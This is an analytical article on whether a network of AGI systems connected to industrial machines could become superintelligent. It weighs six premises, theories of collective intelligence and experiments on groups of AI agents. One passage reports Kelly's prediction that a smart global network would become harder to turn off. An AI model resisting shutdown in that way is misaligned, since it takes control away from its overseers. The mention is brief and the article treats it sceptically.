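# Superintelligence from a network of AGI systems and connected industrial machines

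## What the scenario claims and what it has to assume

Networked superintelligence is a forecast of how artificial intelligence (AI) could far exceed human ability. It starts with many AI systems, each only about as capable as a person, connecting to one another and to the factories, power plants and vehicles of an industrial economy. The traffic between them first makes the network more capable, and the network then improves itself until it exceeds any group of human experts.

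Suppose one such system runs a chip plant, another a power grid and a third a freight fleet. The plant's system sends the grid's system its expected power demand for the night, the grid's system shifts the heaviest load to the windiest hours, and the fleet's system reschedules the trucks that bring the plant its gases. Besides coordinating logistics, the systems share readings and methods. A way of spotting a failing pump at the plant also works on the grid's transformers. The plant makes better chips, the systems move onto those chips, and they use the extra speed to improve one another's software. After enough rounds of this, with thousands of systems taking part, the network solves problems that no company or research field could.

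No founding text sets out the whole argument, but several authors have described parts of it. Masayoshi Son (2024), in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, a message to the shareholders of his investment group SoftBank, described superintelligence as the outcome of a network of AGI models (artificial general intelligence, AI of roughly human level). Jerome Glenn (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, imagined an AGI that learns from sensors and rewrites its own code. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, treat groups of AI agents as one of four routes to superintelligence. The lack of a founding text may be partly because AGI research and industrial research had little contact. Kumpulainen and Terziyan (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence vs. Industry 4.0*,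 mapped 92 articles from three journals and two conferences and found a wide gap between AGI studies and industrial needs, with some signs that it was growing. Their sample predates today's AI agents, so it is mainly relevant to the history of the idea rather than its merits.

### The terms

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system about as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The definition of superintelligence excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Under this definition, a single superintelligence can consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a network can qualify just as one large model can.

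The proposed bar for superintelligence is a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence has to beat such groups reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The technology is fixed at 2010 because newer tools keep making people more capable, and in the extreme case people could build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem. If the group has 20,000 experts, the machine would have to match 200,000 working years within one year. Nobody can run this comparison, so all evidence about it will come from much smaller tasks.

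The AGI systems in the network start far below that level. They need only match a median human, who is not an expert, let alone the equal of a whole research field. The first AGI will still surpass people on many tasks, because current models already do. A system that performs like a human expert in every area, and no better, falls between the two levels. A network of AGI systems that did the work of a first-rate engineering firm would be worth a lot of money but would still not be superintelligent in this sense.

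An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. The systems in the example are agents because they read, plan, send instructions and check the result.

Machine-to-machine communication is the exchange of data between devices or programs with no person relaying it. *Machine-to-machine Communications*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, describes the usual case as sensors, a network and a platform that collects the readings. The messages tend to be short and infrequent, many of the devices have little power, and one installation can include millions of them. An electricity meter that reports once an hour is typical. Two AGI systems that trade plans and program code also communicate machine to machine, but their traffic has little in common with the meter's, so millions of connected meters are no evidence that AGI systems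 would gain by communicating. The International Telecommunication Union's *Unleashing the potential of the Internet of Things* uses a looser term, "machine-oriented communication", which requires only one party that can do without a human. That would include someone checking a thermostat by phone.

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes its usual layers. The bottom layer contains sensors and the actuators that open valves or turn motors. The next layer has controllers that each regulate one process, followed by a layer of screens and software that supervise a production line. The layer above that has systems for the whole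 site, including the "historian", a database of past readings. The top two layers are ordinary business networks. Commands travel down through the layers, and industrial data streams travel up. These streams are the continuous readings, logs and images that machines, plants, grids and vehicles produce.

Compute means processing capacity. Engineers measure calculation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on numbers, and chip speed in FLOP per second.

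Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe three channels for it. AI systems can write better code and design better hardware. They can produce things that save later effort, such as proofs, tools and training data. Or they can divide the work among specialists, which frees resources for a larger and more specialised collective, and so on. This third channel is the closest to the network scenario, but it has produced the least so far. Genewein and colleagues write that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial, and that the efficiency often comes from working in parallel. All three channels can run into a compute bottleneck, where a shortage of compute for experiments limits AI progress even though research labour is plentiful.

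### Six premises

The scenario can come true in full only if six claims hold. The table lists them, and evidence could in principle refute each one.

| Premise | Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Many AGI systems exist, and they have working connections to one another. | Expert surveys and forecasts; observation of agent networks in use |
| Communication | A group of connected AGI systems outperforms its best member when both have the same total compute. | Theory of collective intelligence; experiments on groups of AI agents |
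| Data | A system that learns from industrial data streams gets better at tasks unrelated to the machines they came from. | Experiments on learning from machine and sensor data |
| Access | Owners of industrial machines let the network read from them and send them commands. | Observation of industrial networks in use |
| Compute | The network has enough processing capacity, with connections fast enough for the work. | Engineering measurements |
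| Feedback | Each gain helps to produce the next, and the returns do not die out before the network reaches superintelligence. | Economic models of self-improvement; observation of AI used in AI research |

Nobody can test the full set of premises today, because the nodes premise is still hypothetical. In February 2023 Glenn wrote that AGI did not exist. Researchers now dispute whether any current system qualifies. Genewein and colleagues think none does. They call current models superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough", even though they list hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts among recent achievements. Their definition leaves room for dispute because it doesn't specify which tasks make up "most cognitive tasks", and a system may surpass specialists at proofs while failing at routine work. Experiments on groups of agents therefore have to use stand-ins that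 may be weaker than an AGI, or at least more uneven. If such a group fails to cooperate, that is some evidence against the communication premise, but AGI systems might cooperate better.

The communication premise depends mainly on the condition that compute is equal. Ten agents use roughly ten times the compute of one, so they could do better for that reason alone. A fair comparison gives the best single agent the group's whole compute budget, to think longer or make more attempts. Any advantage the group still has is its collective gain. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether groups use compute more or less efficiently than larger single models, and how far copies of one language model can complement each other at all.

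According to the same paper, however, it is hard to deny that millions or billions of AGI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence, even if every one of them stayed at human level. Such a network could be superintelligent through numbers and speed alone, without any collective gain. Its superintelligence would then come mainly from the compute, and communication between the systems would do little more than distribute the work.

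Industrial readings plainly improve the machines that produce them. Wojtek Borowicz (2014) reported in *Machines are taking control of the world, so why stop them?* that General Electric hoped to use sensors and software to raise the average speed of freight trains by about 20 per cent. Making trains faster does not make a system better at chemistry or contract law, but the scenario has to assume that learning from industrial data would carry over to such unrelated work. The best argument that it might is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained mostly on the products of human thought cannot form new concepts from raw data. If they are right to worry about this, sensor data contains something that text lacks, and a network with sensors and machines in a thousand factories has an advantage over one that learns only from text.

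But the same report contains two reasons for doubt. First, watching other people's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. When an operator closes a valve, the plant's log doesn't record what would have happened with the valve open. To find out, the network has to operate some valves itself, so the data premise depends on the access premise. Second, new concepts about the physical world have to be tested against it, and chemical reactions and heavy machinery take time. A network that depended on the factory floor for its insights would improve only as fast as experiments there could be run, which would remove much of the hoped-for acceleration.

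Asking a plant's owner to let AI systems read its data is also very different from asking to let them command its machines. CISA places small predictive models on the lower layers of operational technology and language models mostly in the business networks at the top, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. Owners may ignore this advice if doing so is profitable enough, but it suggests that AI systems will be allowed to read plant data well before they are allowed to command machines.

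The total compute available is easy to overstate. SoftBank's *It all began with a photo*, a shareholder message of June 2025, puts the number of chips shipped with designs from its subsidiary Arm at more than 325 billion. These chips went into phones, cars, household devices and data centres, and many will have been scrapped by now. A chip in a thermostat adds almost nothing to a calculation that needs constant exchange between processors. Genewein and colleagues point out that even inside a data centre, the time spent moving data between chips can become the main limit. Electricity is another constraint. Even Son, who is about as optimistic as anyone on this subject, thought power shortages could be the biggest bottleneck.

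The feedback premise depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before it. If each gain leads to another half its size, a first improvement of 10 per cent grows to about 20 per cent in total, ignoring compounding, and then the process ends. If each gain is at least as large as the last, improvement continues until something else stops it. Researchers use economic models to try to estimate which case applies to AI research. The loop also needs a way to tell an improvement from a change that merely scores well, and Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers. Industrial machines would help a little because they give clear results, such as whether a wafer works or a train arrives. But those results measure success at making wafers and running trains, and nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence beyond the human level.

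### A strong and a weak reading

The description so far could mean two different things. On the strong reading, communication between enough AGI systems and machines is sufficient to start improvement towards superintelligence, without a larger model, a new algorithm from a laboratory or a new data centre. On the weak reading, superintelligence arrives through several causes acting together, and the network is one of them.

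Son's "network of AGI models stimulating each other to rapidly accelerate their evolution" comes closest to the strong reading. Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, reported that Son compared the models to neurons in a brain when he presented the idea in June 2024. Son gave no mechanism beyond that, and he runs a group with large holdings in the companies that would profit. He describes robots that build, drive and clean as products of superintelligence rather than a source of it.

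Son's version needs four premises: nodes, communication, compute and feedback. The strong reading that includes industry needs all six, in a strict form. The collective gain has to come from exchange alone. The compute has to be in place already, since a new wave of data centres would be a second cause. The feedback has to run inside the network without relying on human researchers to drive it. If nothing general can be learned from the machines' data, or the owners keep the machines closed, the factories no longer support the argument and only Son's claim is left.

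Older machine-to-machine links do not support the strong reading. Borowicz, an enthusiast who thought them essential to further digital growth, conceded in 2014 that they had not led to anything close to AI. A defender can fairly reply that those networks connected sensors and servers, and that AGI systems connected in the same way would produce something different. But the argument then depends much more on the AGI systems themselves and less on the communication between them.

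The weak reading requires much less: AGI systems, the compute to run them and one real contribution from the network. That contribution could be a collective gain on some important class of problems or general lessons from industrial data, for which permission to read the data may be enough. Feedback can run through laboratories where AI does AI research, or superintelligence can come from larger models with little feedback.

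A simple calculation shows how much this difference matters. Someone who gave each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the strong industrial reading about a 26 per cent chance. But the premises are not independent. A network that learned a great deal from machines would give owners a reason to give it access to more of them, and AGI systems good at chip design would ease the shortage of compute. Both effects raise the figure. The slowness of physical experiments lowers it, because the more the network depends on what it learns from factories, the weaker its feedback becomes.

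A single firm negative result, such as a finding that groups of AGI systems never beat one system with the same budget, would refute the strong reading. The weak reading would survive, but it risks being true in an uninteresting way, because almost any useful link between two AI systems contributes something. A better test is to imagine the links cut. The network mattered if superintelligence would then arrive years later or not at all. If larger models in separate data centres would produce it in the same year anyway, the weak reading is true only in a trivial sense.

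## Theoretical arguments that a network can be more intelligent than its members

The idea that a network could become intelligent is much older than AI agents. In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed several ways superhuman intelligence might arise, including that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Vinge did not explain how this would happen, but later authors have tried to.

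### From waking networks to AI services

In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that global computer networks could evolve into an autonomous intelligent system, and he advised engineers on how to encourage this. His plan involved adding AI programs to the network. The programs would supply most of the intelligence, and the network would give them computers to run on and other programs to work with. Goertzel now leads SingularityNET, a decentralised AI project. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira interviewed him about his forecast of AGI in 2029 and superintelligence within months of it.

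Around 2008, the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* that all the computing devices online form a superorganism with behaviour of its own, much as an insect colony does. He tried to make this a claim that evidence could refute. He described four levels of superorganism: manufactured, autonomous, smart and conscious. He suspected that the network had passed the first two and was entering the third.

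Kelly attached a prediction to each level. An autonomous network should develop more feedback loops that steady its traffic. A smart one should learn more languages, answer more questions, handle more money and become harder to turn off. A conscious one should have a map of itself that it actively uses. The predictions for the smart level have mostly come true, but they would also have come true if Google and Amazon had just kept improving their products, so they are no evidence of a superorganism. When Kelly gives a mechanism, it is that the network learns from people. Google's search engine, for example, learned to spell from its users' spelling. This explains how one company's service improved, but gives no reason to think that connecting the devices added anything more. His evidence for consciousness is even weaker. In a 2002 study of some 300 million data packets, about 5 per cent of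 the malformed ones had no known origin, and Kelly wondered whether the network might have created some of them itself.

In 2016, the security expert Bruce Schneier described the internet of things as a single robot the size of the world, with sensors as its eyes and ears, motors and switches as its hands and feet, and the computers in between as its brain. This explains how software could act on the physical world, but not why connecting it to so many machines would make it more intelligent.

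In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. Such a system works through division of labour, so it does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve separately. Extra members help much less with problems that require a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

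Eric Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services (2019) applied the same mechanism to AI products. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model as the claim that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many modular services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. Drexler's version is much easier to believe because it resembles an industry more than a mind.

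### Patchwork AGI and group agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind extend Drexler's idea to today's agents. They argue that the first AGI may be a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills. An agent that can't do a task passes it to one that can, splits it into smaller tasks, or buys the missing skill from another agent. In one of their examples, the agent in charge of a financial report has a second agent find news and company filings, a third extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth run code that analyses the trend. The first agent then writes the summary.

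No single agent in this example can produce the report, but only because each has different tools. If the agent in charge also had the search engine, the document reader and the code interpreter, it could do the job alone. The example shows that agents can benefit from pooling their tools, but it doesn't show that a group reasons better than one agent with all of them.

The economic argument is stronger. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and sellers offer specialized models where those fall short. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to continue even if the best models become much cheaper, because a specialized model may still cost slightly less. On this view, AGI would be a mature economy of agents rather than a single machine, and people would mostly direct it and check its work.

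How soon that happens depends partly on communication standards. Tomašev and colleagues name the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, which let agents find tools and pass each other tasks, and think the spread of such standards may matter as much as the agents' skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains expensive, but it could become dense very quickly if the cost falls to nearly zero. General intelligence might then build up gradually or arrive suddenly with a better orchestrator, a program that decides which agent does what. If a laboratory has to supply that orchestrator, the sudden gain would come partly from a new algorithm and would not fit the strong reading, in which communication alone is sufficient.

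The full scenario starts with AGI systems, while the patchwork hypothesis starts with weaker agents and has AGI as the end result. The argument for the patchwork hypothesis also weakens as single models improve. In 2025 Tomašev and colleagues listed the gaps in single models as a reason to expect a patchwork, and noted that most models could only handle software tasks that take people less than three hours. By May 2026 METR, the organisation behind those measurements, put the figure for one model at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

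Tomašev and colleagues also propose that a network qualifies as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, across enough areas to count as general. As stated, the test doesn't require the network and a lone member to use equal compute, so a network could pass by using more compute, without any collective gain.

Genewein and colleagues consider agents that are already AGI systems. These might form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, which may have beliefs and goals that none of their members hold. A group agent could be centrally run or could emerge from a market. Central control is difficult for people because they communicate slowly, which is why large organisations need layers of managers. The head of an AGI company could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the collective's capability might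 then rise in proportion to its size and speed, or even faster, but they offer this as a possibility rather than a result. They also cite studies of how groups of agents trade speed against the total resources they use. A group that finishes sooner than a single agent may have used more compute, in which case it has saved time without becoming more intelligent.

A third version of the argument starts from the view that intelligence is social by nature. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of one giant mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) appeal to the history of life, in which the great transitions, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were social. The pattern is suggestive, but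 evolution couldn't enlarge a single organism a thousandfold or copy an adult's memories. AI developers can make a model larger and copy everything it has learned, so they have alternatives to cooperation.

According to *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026), Bratton and colleagues argue in their essay that a group's intelligence resides in the rules, procedures, precedents and feedback built into the scaffold, the software that connects the models. They add that a good scaffold can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Anyone can test this claim by keeping the models fixed and changing the scaffold. The claim also implies that more connections won't help much unless someone, or some process, finds good rules for using them.

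Cisco makes a commercial version of this argument. BrothersJudd Blog's *…AND CHEAPER…* (2026) reposts a text from MIT Technology Review Insights in which Vijoy Pandey, head of Cisco's Outshift unit, discusses four healthcare agents that handle symptoms, scheduling, insurance and prescriptions. The agents can exchange data, but a human still has to make the decisions. Outshift proposes an "Internet of Cognition", a layer of software through which agents share intentions, context and reasoning. Pandey says that the intelligence already exists and only the means of connecting it is missing, but agents that understand one another perfectly can still misdiagnose a patient. Cisco sells networking equipment, so it would profit if he were right.

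### When a network counts as one agent

Several of these papers shift easily between the claim that a network is more capable than its members and the claim that it acts as a single agent with its own goals. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define the second claim precisely. They set aside the group's internal workings and ask whether treating the group as one goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does.

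The test compares two models of the same situation. The detailed model contains every member, each with a goal and a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The simple model replaces some or all of the members with one agent. When something changes, such as what one member wants, there are two ways to predict the result in the simple model's terms. One is to work out how all the members respond and then summarise the outcome. The other is to summarise the change first and then use the simple model to work out the outcome. If the two predictions agree for every change under consideration, the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one. The group is a collective agent if the single agent in that model also responds rationally, which in the main version of the theory means that it picks a policy with the highest expected payoff for its goal in all circumstances.

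That definition alone is too broad, because a rock counts as a rational agent if its goal assigns the same value to every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is a common design for learning systems called actor-critic. The critic's goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair behaves as one agent that maximises it, so a group can have a goal that none of its members has.

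They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if every member keeps the same policy whatever the other members' policies are and however its surroundings work. The proof assumes that the simple model keeps all the information the group acts on and that every change in the simple model corresponds to a possible change in the detailed one. An electricity meter that runs the same program whatever happens elsewhere is such a member, so connecting millions of them produces no agent in this sense. This is a problem for the oldest version of the idea. The proof doesn't apply to AGI systems that adjust their policies to one another, but that doesn't guarantee that they form a collective agent.

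Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much their own country pollutes. Each citizen's payoff is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and lose from the world total. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a payoff of the same form.

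The results depended on the voting rule. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule charges voters for the loss their votes impose on others. Under this rule, the average prediction error was 0.062, which is 95 per cent lower than the 1.254 for a baseline that assumed no change. When each country adopted the median vote, the error was 89 per cent lower than the baseline. When it adopted the choice of one randomly selected citizen, the error was 9 per cent higher, perhaps partly because the outcome was random. The number of citizens was the same throughout. The simulation is a deliberately simple proof of concept, but it suggests that the rules for combining decisions can determine whether a group acts as a unit.

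A group can act as a single agent without being intelligent. A committee, for example, can pursue one goal consistently and choose badly every time. Solving very hard problems doesn't require a common goal either, as research fields show. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by performance, so a network could in principle qualify without being one agent.

### Brains, firms and markets

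Much of the idea's appeal comes from things that already seem to work this way. The brain is the most popular example, and Son used it too. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who argued in 1986 that a mind consists of many small processes, each too simple to need any thought, which produce intelligence when they join "in certain very special ways". Brains therefore show that unintelligent parts can form an intelligent whole, but not that intelligent parts form a more intelligent one, or that more communication between the parts is better. During a generalised epileptic seizure, for example, huge numbers of neurons fire in step and the person loses consciousness.

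Firms and research institutes are a closer match, because their members are already intelligent. Both Genewein and colleagues and Tomašev and colleagues note that a modern research institution can tackle problems that no single polymath could. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research goes further and claims that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). His examples in Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl says superintelligence is already here and it's social* include markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities. He is surely right that such groups can do what no individual can, but Genewein and colleagues treat them as the standard that a superintelligence has to beat.

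The reasons firms outperform individuals also apply only partly to AI. One person can master perhaps two professions in a lifetime and can't copy that expertise into anyone else, so a hospital needs surgeons, pharmacists and accountants. A single AI model may already know something of all three jobs, and its copies know exactly the same things. But a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and it may lack specialised training or permission to use a particular database. A group of models can get around these limits by dividing the work among its members, as a hospital does with its staff.

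Fast communication might even hinder abstract thinking. Genewein and colleagues cite Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can communicate so little of what they think. Machines that can send each other everything have less need to compress it into concepts, and may not learn to. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data seems to give models some human abstractions, though they are unsure whether that is enough.

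Markets combine knowledge that no participant has in full. When the price of copper rises, a manufacturer can respond by using less of it without knowing whether a mine has flooded or demand has grown. This works because the participants know and want different things. Copies of one AGI system with the same information and goals would learn little from each other through prices, although copies that ran different factories would learn more. Markets can also fail all at once. Kelly included a chart of the crash of October 2008 to support his argument, because the world's markets moved together as if they were one organism. Moving together is a serious weakness in a network that is supposed to reason well, because members that make the same mistake at the same time cannot correct one another.

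### A thousand judges who make the same mistakes

It is possible to calculate how much shared mistakes cost. Suppose that n judges each estimate the same quantity, such as the remaining life of a turbine, and that the group takes the average. Each judge's error has variance s², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the average error is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m judges made fully independent errors, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

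m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r = 0.3, the average of a thousand judges is only about as accurate as the average of 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent judges (r = 0). Adding more judges can never raise that number above 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges | 1 million judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
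| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and the real figure will differ between tasks. But AI systems that share training data, or are copies of one model, are likely to make similar errors. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because this reduces conflicts of interest between them. The similarity also makes the agents worse at catching one another's mistakes. Communication can increase the correlation further if one agent's confident early answer persuades the others.

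Even the gain from 1 to 3.3 may not come from the group. A single system with as much compute as a thousand copies could produce a thousand estimates and average them itself. It would do equally well if its estimates were no more alike than those of the separate copies.

Adding a judge whose errors are unrelated to the group's can help much more than adding another copy of an existing member. The thousand judges with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 3.3 independent judges. One more judge of equal skill but with unrelated errors raises that to 4.3, if the group weights the new opinion by its accuracy. Another thousand judges like the originals would raise it by only about 0.004, while even a single judge with unrelated errors and twice the error variance would add 0.5. This may be the best theoretical reason for connecting AGI systems to industrial machines. A vibration sensor on the turbine also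 makes errors, but they are unlikely to be the same as those of a model trained on text. However, this benefit applies to the turbine, and whether it extends to unrelated work is a separate question.

### When specialisation gets around the limit

The formula describes judges who all answer the same question. A good organisation usually divides a problem among its members instead, as a car factory gives its workers different jobs. When each member solves a different part, their work adds up, and the ceiling of 1/r doesn't apply.

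But when work is split, an error in any one part can spoil the whole. Suppose a design has 50 parts, and each specialist gets their part right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 50 parts are right only 36 per cent of the time. If tests at each step catch nine errors out of ten, and these are fixed, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Division of labour therefore works best where mistakes are easy to detect, as in software with good tests or mathematics with a proof checker. Where the only check is the opinion of other agents, those agents are acting as judges, so the formula applies to them again.

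Easy checking also makes brute force effective. If one attempt at a proof has a 1 per cent chance of success, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a success, and the proof checker will identify it. A network could achieve a lot this way, but one system with the same compute could make the same thousand attempts. Repeated attempts also won't produce a step that is beyond the abilities of every copy.

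A group can beat a single system with equal compute only if its members differ in ways that matter to the task. Genewein and colleagues attribute the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and the diversity that comes from specialisation. Parallel work mostly adds speed, and today's AI groups have little of this diversity. Telling a general model that it is a chemist doesn't add to its knowledge of chemistry. Separate training, different tools or access to different data can give members different abilities.

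Cheap specialists can also increase the amount of work a fixed budget buys. If they can do 90 per cent of the work at a tenth of the price, and the expensive model does the rest, the total cost falls to 19 per cent of the original, so the same money buys about five times as much work. However, the quality of the remaining 10 per cent is still limited by the expensive model's ability. If that part contains the hardest step, the network can do far more of the same kind of work but still cannot solve problems that were previously too difficult.

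Coordination uses up some of the gain. A thousand agents that all talk to one another need 499,500 separate connections, while a central coordinator needs only 1,000. If each agent sends it a 1,000-word report, the coordinator has a million words to read. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models can take in several books in seconds, so the reading itself is manageable. The coordinator also has to notice when reports contradict each other and decide which of them is wrong. If it can't do that better than the agents can, its judgment limits how well the whole group performs.

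Specialisation has its clearest advantage where the members know things that no one can or will collect in one place. A chip plant may refuse to send its production data to a power company but allow its own AGI system to answer questions about the data. A single system without access to the plant couldn't make up for the missing data, however much compute it had. The network would then be more capable than any of its members because the data is divided among different owners, and it would lose this advantage if they shared everything with one system.

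## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Researchers can already test the communication premise on a small scale, with groups of today's agents standing in for AGI systems. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, give the condition that such a group has to meet. Suppose agent i, working alone on task x, achieves the result fᵢ(x), and n agents who interact under a set of rules I together achieve the result g. The group shows collective intelligence if

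g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

The right-hand side is the best member's result because a group with one excellent agent could beat the average member just by letting that agent answer. The rules (I) matter because agents that never read each other's messages are just n separate agents, however capable each one is.

### Why compute has to be equal

The inequality doesn't account for compute, so a group can satisfy it just by using more compute. Language models answer partly at random, and the most common of five answers is right more often than a single answer. A group can therefore improve even if its agents exchange no useful messages.

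*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) cites results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a simple majority vote among five agents before they debated was right 74.7 per cent of the time, and the group's answer after debate was right 71.5 per cent of the time. Debate therefore made the group less accurate, though it remained more accurate than a single answer.

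*PACE* proposes a rule for such comparisons. To show a gain from communication, a team must beat a non-communicating system that used at least as much compute. A gain is ruled out if a non-communicating system did as well with no more compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this rule to nine published studies. In 123 cases, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a vote over several answers. In 53 of those cases, the team did no better than the vote. Six of the nine studies set out to check earlier claims sceptically, so the proportion may be lower in the literature as a whole.

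There is also a mathematical reason to expect little from many of these debates. If all agents have the same evidence, their messages cannot add information about the answer beyond that evidence. Discussion may still help them think, but it competes with other uses of the same compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can do better: the agents hold different evidence, something outside the group can check their answers, or they make different mistakes.

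### Two million agents with little to say to each other

Li and colleagues looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social network where more than two million AI agents post and comment. They added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, to post tasks without steering the discussion.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many academic fields. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. On MoltBook, at least one comment had the right answer for 0.19 per cent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached it for 0.14 per cent. The MoltBook rates were low mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments.

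On the 35 questions that did receive comments, the discussions reached the right answer 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.3 and 20.0 per cent for the two models alone, a difference of only two to four questions. Li and colleagues also removed the explicit answers from these discussions and gave the rest to nine models as background reading. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

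The agents did no better on easier tasks. In one, they had to solve a primary-school maths problem by combining facts from several comments. Of 103 posts with such a problem, 93 received no replies, although 11 of the 12 agents that tried to solve a problem got it right. In another task, they only had to continue a count. Of 50 posts, 35 received no replies, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the other posts gave the right next number.

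The study did not hold compute equal, and most of the questions probably received hardly any compute on MoltBook, so it is weak evidence about what agents can achieve when they work together. It is still good evidence that connecting agents doesn't make them work together. This counts against the strong reading, in which communication is enough to start the process. AGI systems that ran a chip plant and the power grid supplying it would at least have a reason to answer each other.

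### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Teams do much better when someone gives them a shared task and a structure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams had a lead agent and also let the other agents talk to each other.

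| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative to the single agent | Worst team, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

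Across all tasks and team types, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Teams helped most in financial analysis and did worst in Minecraft. Financial analysis splits naturally into parts. One agent can read the news and regulations, another the company's filings, and a third can study its operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. The team gave one agent the recipe to research and another the inventory to check, though every agent could already see the inventory. These extra jobs used up effort needed to craft the item.

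Kim and colleagues gave all systems the same budget of reasoning tokens (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), but the centralised teams must have used more tokens in total than the single agents. The two succeeded about equally often overall, while the single agents had three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. The extra tokens may account for some of the teams' 81 per cent gain in financial analysis, but the gain is still large and is the best experimental support for the communication premise among the studies here.

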